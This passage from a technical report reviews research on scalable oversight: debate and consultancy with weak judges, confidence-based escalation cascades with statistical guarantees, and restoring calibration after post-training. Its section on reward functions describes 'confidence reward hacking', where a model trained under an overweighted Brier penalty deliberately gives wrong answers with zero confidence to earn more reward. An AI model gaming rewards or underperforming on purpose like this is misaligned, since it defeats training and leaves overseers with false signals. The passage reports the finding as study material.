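More correct verdicts could account for about half of debate's improvement, and the rest must come from confidence that better matched whether the verdicts were correct. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, so almost all the deterioration came from misplaced confidence. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by an average of 20 points with the adviser and about 10 points with a debate. Even after debate, the Brier score was only a little better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%, and overconfidence was worst at confidence levels above 80%.

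The two groups of judges weren't strictly comparable. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The similar starting scores suggest that the selected judges didn't know more about the claims, but these judges may have been better at weighing arguments.

### Adding a critic to a weaker judge

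In a training pipeline, the judge would usually be a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, the same model as the proposer, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues its case. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then rules the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy baseline leaves out the critic.

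The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, for which the true verdicts are known. The study measured performance by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions it labels correct, and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for incorrect solutions. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of accurate verdicts for which the judge checked the solution itself, based on a review of the transcripts.

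| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points of macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

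Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it. Using a stronger model as the critic was not enough by itself. In each of the five pairs, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

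The successful critics reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions that judges rejected. If approval gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, the gap in average reward between right and wrong solutions therefore grows by about 0.07 to 0.10. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so developers who only need a label could skip the later rounds.

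Because these labels are verdicts without probabilities, the experiment doesn't show whether a critic improves the judge's calibration. With a critic, a judge that gave probabilities could approve fewer wrong solutions and still be just as overconfident about the ones it approved.

### When the advisers settle the disagreement themselves

Another proposal takes most of the decision away from the weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two advisers that disagree try to find the truth together. In each round, they identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers.

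The main theorem states that this does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough, provided that both advisers are reasonably calibrated. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose exactly one adviser starts with the right answer. A judge who must choose between two opposing answers is right with probability $q$, which approaches 0.5 for a very weak judge. Let $R$ be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the right answer and $W$ the share that end in agreement on the wrong one. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer and is equally good at settling whatever disagreements remain, its accuracy is $R + q(1 - R - W)$. This is greater than $q$ when

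$$\frac{R}{W} > \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q = 0.5$, the advisers only have to agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one, but at $q = 0.8$ they have to agree on the right answer more than four times as often. Calibration matters because an adviser should defer when it has less reason to be sure than the other. If the adviser with the wrong answer is usually the more confident one, the other tends to defer, and discussion produces more wrong agreements than right ones.

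The formal assumption has problems. Jiang and colleagues measure calibration with a Brier score, $\beta$, and their lemma bounds an adviser's error rate at $4\beta$. As printed, $\beta$ compares the adviser's confidence in the correct answer with whether the adviser chooses it. An adviser that is always certain of the wrong answer then has a perfect score of 0 but an error rate of 100%, so the lemma is false. It holds if $\beta$ is computed from the adviser's confidence in whichever answer it chose, as they appear to do in their experiments. That confidence is at least 0.5, so each mistake adds at least 0.25 to the sum that is averaged to give $\beta$.

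Even under the corrected lemma, calibration alone does not guarantee a low error rate. An adviser that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its $\beta$ is 0.24, so the lemma guarantees only that its error rate is at most 96%. Weighting the experiments' published scores by how often each kind of move occurred gives all four advisers a $\beta$ between 0.24 and 0.27, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about them.

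The advisers reported their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. An adviser that always said "high" would have a $\beta$ of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Jiang and colleagues take the low scores on right answers as a sign of good calibration, but any adviser that usually reports high confidence would also get low scores on those answers.

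Discussion nevertheless did better than debate on average. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1% of the time after discussion, 49.2% after debate, and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two advisers. Most of the gain came from one pair of advisers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, discussion averaged 56.5%, above debate's 52.2% but below the 59.3% for separate arguments.

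Discussion failed most clearly when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The two advisers almost always agreed, but mostly on the wrong answer. Judges were right only about 38% of the time after these discussions, compared with about 57% when they read the same advisers' separate arguments. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers, so it caught almost no mistakes that the advisers shared. Agreement also removes the most obvious reason to send such a question to a stronger reviewer.

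## Passing uncertain judgments to a stronger reviewer

Sending cases to a stronger reviewer saves effort only if there is a way to tell which cases need it. In selective evaluation, a cheap judge settles the cases where its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. The TikTok labelling system described at the start of the report works this way. People who oversee AI models they don't trust can also use a monitor's suspicion score to choose what to check.

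To judge how well the arrangement works, the operator can measure coverage, which is the share of cases the system settles without the stronger reviewer, and the error rate among those cases. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage but usually raises the error rate too. Because most judges aren't calibrated, the operator needs labelled examples to choose the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

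Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold for a model that judges which of two responses people would prefer. The user sets $\alpha$, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and $\delta$, the acceptable chance of missing that target. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of comparisons that people have labelled, usually 500 in these experiments.
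2. Record the judge's choice and confidence on each one.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the calibration cases above it, $n$, and the cases among them where the judge disagrees with people, $k$. Then compute the highest true error rate that is still compatible with so few disagreements:

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

4. If $R^{+}$ is at most $\alpha$, lower the threshold and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

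Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1. If the judge disagrees with people on 6 of 100 accepted cases, $R^{+}$ is about 10.3% and the threshold fails. If it disagrees on 12 of 200, the observed rate is the same, but $R^{+}$ is about 8.8% and the threshold passes.

For the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, a judge with answer $f(x)$ and confidence $c(x)$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \ge \hat\lambda\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

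with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. This is an average over all accepted cases, so the judge can still do much worse on one kind of case. The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, not truth. In scalable oversight, where people may be unable to label the calibration set correctly, it would certify that the judge repeats their mistakes.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tried one departure from this assumption by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and testing on responses from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. The shift was mild, since the questions came from the same platform and the judges stayed the same. Updating the judge would change both its choices and its confidence,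 so the guarantee would no longer hold for the old threshold.

### Simulated annotators and coverage

As with HyPAC, a poor ranking reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds. To improve the ranking, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator. They average the judge's probabilities for each response and use the higher average as the confidence. If the five probabilities for response A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.74.

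On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with pairs of responses, these simulated annotators improved both calibration and ranking.

| Judge | ECE, token probability → simulated annotators | AUROC, token probability → simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 → 0.095 | 0.642 → 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 → 0.058 | 0.581 → 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 → 0.075 | 0.457 → 0.632 |

Verbalized confidence ranked cases poorly for all three judges, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.55. Simulated annotators did better, but imitating particular people may have contributed little to the improvement. When the researchers assigned random labels to the example comparisons, GPT-4-turbo still had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705. Most of the gain on this dataset seems to have come from averaging over different prompts.

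The full system uses three judges in sequence, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B goes first, GPT-3.5-turbo takes the cases where Mistral's confidence is below its threshold, and GPT-4-turbo takes what remains. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict. The table compares this cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone, whose threshold is set as if its confidence were calibrated (0.90 for a 90% target). Each figure summarizes 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

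| Dataset and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries), 90% | GPT-4-turbo, uncalibrated threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| TL;DR (summaries), 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | GPT-4-turbo, uncalibrated threshold | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The statistical bound was essential. When the researchers instead chose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate met the target, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in only about half the runs. This is expected, because an observed error rate can easily be lower than the true one.

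On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the cascade's accepted judgments. But with five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as prompting GPT-4-turbo once for every case. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much and still covered 60.9% of cases, so the extra prompts added little benefit.

The cases the cascade declined are also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human annotators chose the majority answer on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it accepted. A single person reviewing the declined cases would therefore often disagree with the majority too.

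### A threshold before and after post-training

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) starts from the observation that post-training often leaves models systematically overconfident. In a hypothetical example, an operator uses a fixed threshold and accepts every label that a judge model gives with a confidence of at least 0.9. Before post-training, 40% of the judge's labels meet the threshold, and 3% of those are wrong. After post-training, 85% meet it, and 12% of those are wrong.

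| | Accepted | Error rate | Unreviewed errors | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, threshold 0.9 | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 6,000 |
| After tuning, threshold 0.9 | 8,500 | 12% | 1,020 | 1,500 |
| After tuning, new threshold, ranking intact | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 6,000 |
| After tuning, new threshold, ranking lost above 0.9 | 4,000 | 12% | 480 | 6,000 |

With the threshold unchanged after the upgrade, reviewers have a quarter as much work as before but miss more than eight times as many errors. Measuring only workload would make the upgrade look like a success.

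The third row applies if tuning raised the scores without changing their order. Cases that used to score 0.9 might now score 0.99, so moving the threshold to 0.99 accepts the same 4,000 cases as before. The operator needs new labelled examples to find that threshold, but loses nothing else.

In the last row, the errors are spread evenly over the 8,500 cases above 0.9. A higher threshold accepts fewer cases, but 12% of them are still wrong. If the target were 5%, the test in *Trust or Escalate* would normally reject every threshold, and all 10,000 cases would go to review. That is safe, but the judge no longer saves any work. Real models may fall in between. Rounding adds to the problem, because no threshold can separate scores that are all exactly 1.

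### Learning a better ranking

If everything depends on the ranking, one remedy is to train for it. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, even with simulated annotators. They trained a small neural network to produce a better score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different selections of example preferences. For a case $i$ on which the judge agrees with people and a case $j$ on which it doesn't, the loss is

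$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(C_i - C_j - \gamma)/0.1}\right),$$

where $C$ is the network's score and $\gamma$ is the margin by which $C_i$ should exceed $C_j$. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 in the right order give a loss of 0.13. The same scores in the wrong order give 4.02. A wide margin separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so training adjusts $\gamma$ as well. Only the difference between scores matters, so they aren't probabilities and still need a threshold from a calibration set.

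With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC on AlpacaEval rose from 0.616 with simulated annotators to 0.705. The next table shows how often a cascade of three open models met a target of 85% agreement.

| Runs that met the target | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Learned score | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

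Coverage also rose, by about two to six percentage points. The method requires roughly 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and many more prompts. If it uses every possible selection from five examples for each of five annotators, each new case takes 155 prompts instead of five.

With $\delta = 0.1$, all the figures in the table should be around 90% or higher. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to a failure of monotonicity, the assumption that a higher threshold means a lower error rate. I don't think this can fully explain them. If the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, the test can end on a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it meets, and the bound allows that for at most 10% of calibration sets, however poor the ranking is. A poor ranking should make the test stop early and reduce coverage.

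In the worst result, the same cascade with plain token probabilities accepted 58.6% of HH-RLHF cases and met the target in none of 1,000 runs. Using three judges gives the system more chances to fail, but not enough to explain this result, so the experiment must have departed from the theorem's conditions in some way. The improved AUROCs are good evidence for the learned score, but the success rates are weaker evidence on whether the original guarantee is sound.

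### More than two responses

Ranking judgments by confidence is harder when the judge must choose among many responses, because its probability is spread over all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened for 14% of threshold pairs with five responses and 34% with twenty.

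Their solution has two stages. The first sets a shortlist length so that the shortlist includes the response people prefer in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of cases. To find this length, they rank the candidates in each calibration case by the judge's score and note the position of the preferred response. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the length is the 90th smallest of these positions. The second stage accepts the judge's choice only if its score exceeds the next best on the shortlist by a threshold, which is set by the same kind of binomial test with an error limit of $\varepsilon$. Within the shortlist, only 2% of threshold pairs were out of order when there were twenty candidates.

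The two stages together guarantee agreement of at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ on accepted cases, again with probability $1-\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 10%, the guarantee is only 81%, and raising it to 90% requires both to be about 5%. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred response less often as the second-stage threshold rises. The researchers checked this on their data, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

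### JEV and confident errors in current judges

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested selective evaluation with current models. JEV is a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge in most of the experiments. The other language models wrote out their probabilities along with their verdicts.

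The study tested judges on RewardBench (choosing the better of two replies), JudgeBench (choosing the correct answer from two to a hard question) and HaluEval (checking an answer against supplied evidence). The table gives the share of each judge's errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. The HaluEval column is calculated from the published counts and accuracies.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
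|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% | about 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% | about 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% | – |

Accepting a judge's confident verdicts can be low-risk even when a large share of its errors are made with high confidence. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on only 2.0% of its verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or above, while JEV was wrong on 6.5%. GPT-6 makes few errors on JudgeBench in total, so even a quarter of them is a small number.

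Li and colleagues warn that many apparent errors on HaluEval come from faulty labels. One member of the team rechecked disputed answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Of 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support. Across the full sample of 240 answers, corrections reduced JEV's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. The high HaluEval figures are therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. Anyone who used those labels to set a threshold would also count correct verdicts as errors and send too many cases for review.

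Reversing the order of two responses can reveal errors without labels, because if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. JEV changed its verdict on 95 pairs, and its original confidence was at least 0.9 on only 3 of them. The same was true for 0 of 23 pairs with GPT-6, 40 of 77 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 131 of 187 with Qwen3.5-27B. Sending judgments with confidence below 0.9 to a stronger reviewer would therefore catch nearly all of these order effects for JEV and GPT-6, but fewer than half for the other two judges.

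JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. JEV's AUROC was 0.870 when the right answer was more elaborate, 0.839 when the styles matched, and 0.764 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among judgments with confidence of 0.9 or above, the error rate was 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the wrong answer was. In the latter group, a threshold of 0.99 left only 5 errors in 354 accepted pairs, but sent 76% of pairs to GPT-6. On free-form responses with no reference text, JEV's AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

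Despite these limits, passing uncertain cases to GPT-6 worked well on comparisons of replies. With a threshold of 0.9 chosen in advance, the cascade sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs that JEV had got wrong. The cascade was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges make partly different mistakes and JEV passed on most of the pairs it had got wrong.

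The right threshold varied between tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV passed 25% of the RewardBench pairs and 65% of the JudgeBench pairs to the stronger judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the selection rule set the threshold at 0.7 using a mixed set of 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. That threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, a loss that a single average over both would have hidden.

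For a live test on two new sets of difficult questions, the researchers used 100 labelled pairs to set a separate threshold for each set. They required a pessimistic estimate of the cascade's accuracy to be within two points of GPT-6's. With the resulting thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, at 90.2% on 570 pairs. Because JEV alone was right on only 76.1%, maintaining that accuracy meant sending 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

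The test compares the cascade with GPT-6, which was wrong on nearly 10% of the pairs, so it doesn't guarantee correctness. A stronger judge also can't correct a mistake it shares with the first judge. On the three main benchmarks, JEV gave 2,332 of 4,850 items a confidence of exactly 1 and got about 2% of them wrong according to the labels. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of those 2,332 items, so sending the whole group to GPT-6 would have barely changed accuracy.

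### When an upgrade removes the signal

In *Alignment is not free* (2025), the content-moderation company Variance reported that a model upgrade had removed the confidence signal the company used to route cases. According to the online discussion of the post, the new model was GPT-4.1 mini. Variance suspected that alignment training was responsible, because OpenAI had found that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated.

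In the discussion, the post's author called this explanation speculation and "more of a hunch", and wondered whether anyone could reproduce the effect. Another participant objected that the OpenAI models the company used earlier had also been through such training, and noted that the post itself mentioned distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) as a possible cause. The case remains one company's unreplicated account, but it is a plausible example of the problem in the last row of the threshold table, where a new threshold can't restore the old performance.

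An upgrade can also remove access to the signal. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, for example, criticizes the restrictions on log-probabilities in GPT-5 models. After such an upgrade, a company whose router relies on token probabilities would need another signal and a new threshold. It could count the verdicts of five simulated annotators instead of averaging their probabilities, but a majority can only be three, four or five votes, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

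## Restoring calibration after post-training

When post-training has inflated a model's confidence, a new threshold may be enough for deciding which cases to review. It doesn't help methods that calculate with the probability itself, such as soft labels or Bayes' rule. Researchers have tried to correct the probabilities by rescaling them, by retraining the model, and by rewarding it for stating honest probabilities. Rescaling and retraining mostly act on token probabilities, while rewards mostly act on verbalized confidence, and correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

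### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. A developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples, without changing the model's weights.

With two options and a logit margin $m$, temperature scaling changes the confidence in the chosen answer to $\sigma(|m|/T)$. At $T = 2$, margins of 4.6, 2 and 0.4 give confidences of 0.91, 0.73 and 0.55 instead of 0.99, 0.88 and 0.60. The chosen answers and their ranking by confidence stay the same, so the AUROC does not change. With three or more options, the ranking can change. At the same temperature, an answer at 0.63 with two alternatives at 0.185 each drops to 0.48, while an answer at 0.51 where one alternative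 has the other 0.49 only drops to 0.505.

In a two-way choice, a threshold of 0.9 after scaling with $T = 2$ accepts the same cases as a threshold of 0.988 before scaling. Temperature scaling can therefore correct for a threshold fixed in advance, but so can moving the threshold. Scaling is more useful when the probability is used in a calculation. The overconfident student in the EM posterior example gave 0.98 to answers that were right 60% of the time, and a temperature of 9.6 would have lowered that to the correct 0.60.

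Rescaling can't help when the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier threshold example, 12% of the cases above 0.9 were wrong, whatever their exact score. The best correction would give all of them about 0.88, and a threshold of 0.9 would then accept none. Using a single temperature for every kind of input also works poorly if the model is overconfident on one task and calibrated on another.

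### Retraining the answer probabilities

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to preference collapse, in which a model trained on preferences comes to favour one reply too strongly. This bias carries over to the answer letters A to D. The paper's remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, starts from the finished model because developers often have no access to earlier versions. Its basic form is ordinary supervised training on questions and correct letters from the relevant subject, such as medicine, which mainly lowers confidence in wrong answers. Across several models and alignment methods, the remedy reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%.

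They also describe when such a repair should cost accuracy. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, and $a$ the model's actual accuracy. The limits are

$$0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(a^* - a) \;\text{ if } a \le a^*, \qquad 0 < \mathrm{ECE} \le 2(a - a^*) \;\text{ if } a > a^*.$$

They call the first range calibratable and the second non-calibratable. If $a^*$ is 60%, a model at 50% accuracy can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while one at 65% can't. The upper limits hold only for suitably trained models, since a badly overconfident one can exceed them. Xiao and colleagues place most preference-tuned models in the calibratable range and report that heavy fine-tuning for accuracy moves them into the non-calibratable one. For models in the non-calibratable range, they add a penalty to the loss. The method sorts training examples into bins by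 confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, uses that accuracy to set the confidence targets, and repeats as the model changes.

The boundary is better understood as a practical limit of training than as a property of calibration. A model could have zero ECE at any accuracy better than guessing if it kept all its answers and gave each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The theorems behind the limits also assume that the model can represent any probability distribution. Under that assumption, a model could be always right and always certain, and therefore calibrated, so $a^*$ would be 100% and the non-calibratable range would disappear.

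Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning also repairs token probabilities, including those for "Yes" and "No" when the model checks its own answer. Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For open-ended tasks, they trained the model on its own correct solutions (self-distillation), since training on someone else's can damage the model. On GSM8K, training on the dataset's original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own raised it to 94.6%. The repaired confidence was good enough to decide when the model should look up documents. On trivia questions, the model achieved 95% of the largest possible accuracy gain with 58% of the lookups.

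Both kinds of fine-tuning need correct labels, which in scalable oversight may not exist for the questions that matter most.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Luo and colleagues propose using the base model to calibrate the post-trained model. In the simplest version, the post-trained model chooses the answer and the base model supplies the probability. If the post-trained model gives option B 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.70, the developer records 0.70. Alternatively, the developer can use a set of questions, without their correct answers, to choose a temperature that makes the post-trained model's confidence match the base model's.

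Huang and colleagues found that their base models made few high-confidence errors, which suggests that the base model's confidence is worth using to recalibrate the post-trained model. But a base model's calibration concerns the answers it would choose itself. If post-training has taught the model to answer a question that the base model gets wrong, the base model may assign the right answer a probability of only 0.20, which is far too low for the post-trained model. A developer could fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree, but would then have little evidence about the questions where they disagree. The approach also suits direct answers best, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models were miscalibrated when they reasoned through mathematics. And outside users of a commercial model can rarely query its base version.

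### Rewarding honest stated confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), developed by Mehul Damani, Isha Puri and colleagues at MIT, trains verbalized confidence. The model answers a question and states a confidence $c$. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty:

$$r = \begin{cases}1 - (1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

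If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2.$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = p$. With $p = 0.6$, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1. The highest expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also gets more reward by being right more often.

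According to *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's account of the work, RLCR cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 90% while keeping or improving its accuracy. This held on the training tasks and on six datasets the model hadn't trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than it was at the start. RLCR also did better than a separate classifier trained afterwards to predict which answers were right.

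Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward on factual questions, giving $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated 35.8% would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.23. The trained model scored better, at 0.166, so it had learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones rather than just lowering its confidence on every answer. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 dropped from 88.6% to 3.9%.

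The same researchers also trained the model to insert a written marker in its reasoning when a step seems unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong one earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Including the marker therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left about four in ten unmarked. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which may explain much of that gain.

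### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The size of the Brier penalty matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, multiply it by a weight $k$. A model that answers as well as it can and states its true probability then earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0. With $k = 1$ (RLCR), an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average, which is better whenever $p$ is above 0. With $k = 2$, it earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. On a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that the Brier reward prevents it only if $k$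 is at most 1.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The tasks were mathematics problems from BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA in which the model answers from supplied documents. The easy HotpotQA questions come with both relevant documents, and the hard ones have both removed.

| Accuracy by reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
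|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR ($k = 1$) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| $k = 2$ | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only the Brier penalty, the model can avoid any loss by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Its ECE on BigMath was 0.005, far better than RLCR's, although it answered almost nothing correctly. With $k = 2$, accuracy on HotpotQA fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on BigMath barely changed, so the model doesn't always learn to exploit this loophole. Training can also go badly when the loophole is closed. Another reward in the same paper, which meets the same theoretical conditions as RLCR but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points.

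RLCR did well on BigMath overall. Its ECE was 0.024 and its AUROC 0.820, compared with 0.317 and 0.528 for training that rewarded only correctness, and accuracy was nearly the same. But the model's stated confidence was about 9 points too low on the easiest third of problems, and the published averages imply that it was about 19 points too high on the hardest third. Some difference like this is expected if the model can't fully tell which problems are hard. Still, someone who used the model only on hard problems would find it much more overconfident than the overall ECE suggests.

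### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues found a drawback to RLCR that the MIT researchers did not. On the 2024 AIME competition, RLCR and a similar method improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but left it clearly less accurate than ordinary GRPO did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Training for accuracy moves probability toward correct responses, which tend to have higher confidence, so average confidence rises. But improving an overconfident model's calibration requires average confidence to fall.

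Their proof makes the conflict look more general than it is, because it holds accuracy fixed when working out which change would reduce the calibration error. In practice, training for accuracy can also reduce that error by raising accuracy closer to the model's confidence, as it did in their GRPO run.

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning tokens only for accuracy and the confidence tokens only for calibration. This should also prevent the reward hacking that Tan and colleagues describe, since the reasoning tokens are not rewarded for reaching a wrong answer that matches a low stated confidence. The same weights still produce both kinds of tokens, so training one can affect the other.

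DCPO also makes the target for confidence less noisy by using group accuracy, the fraction of the model's sampled responses to a question that are correct. When five of eight responses are correct, group accuracy is 0.625, whereas a single response can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.49 with one response to 0.17 with eight. Group accuracy alone would teach the model to state the same confidence for right and wrong responses to the same question, so DCPO combines it with the correctness of each response.

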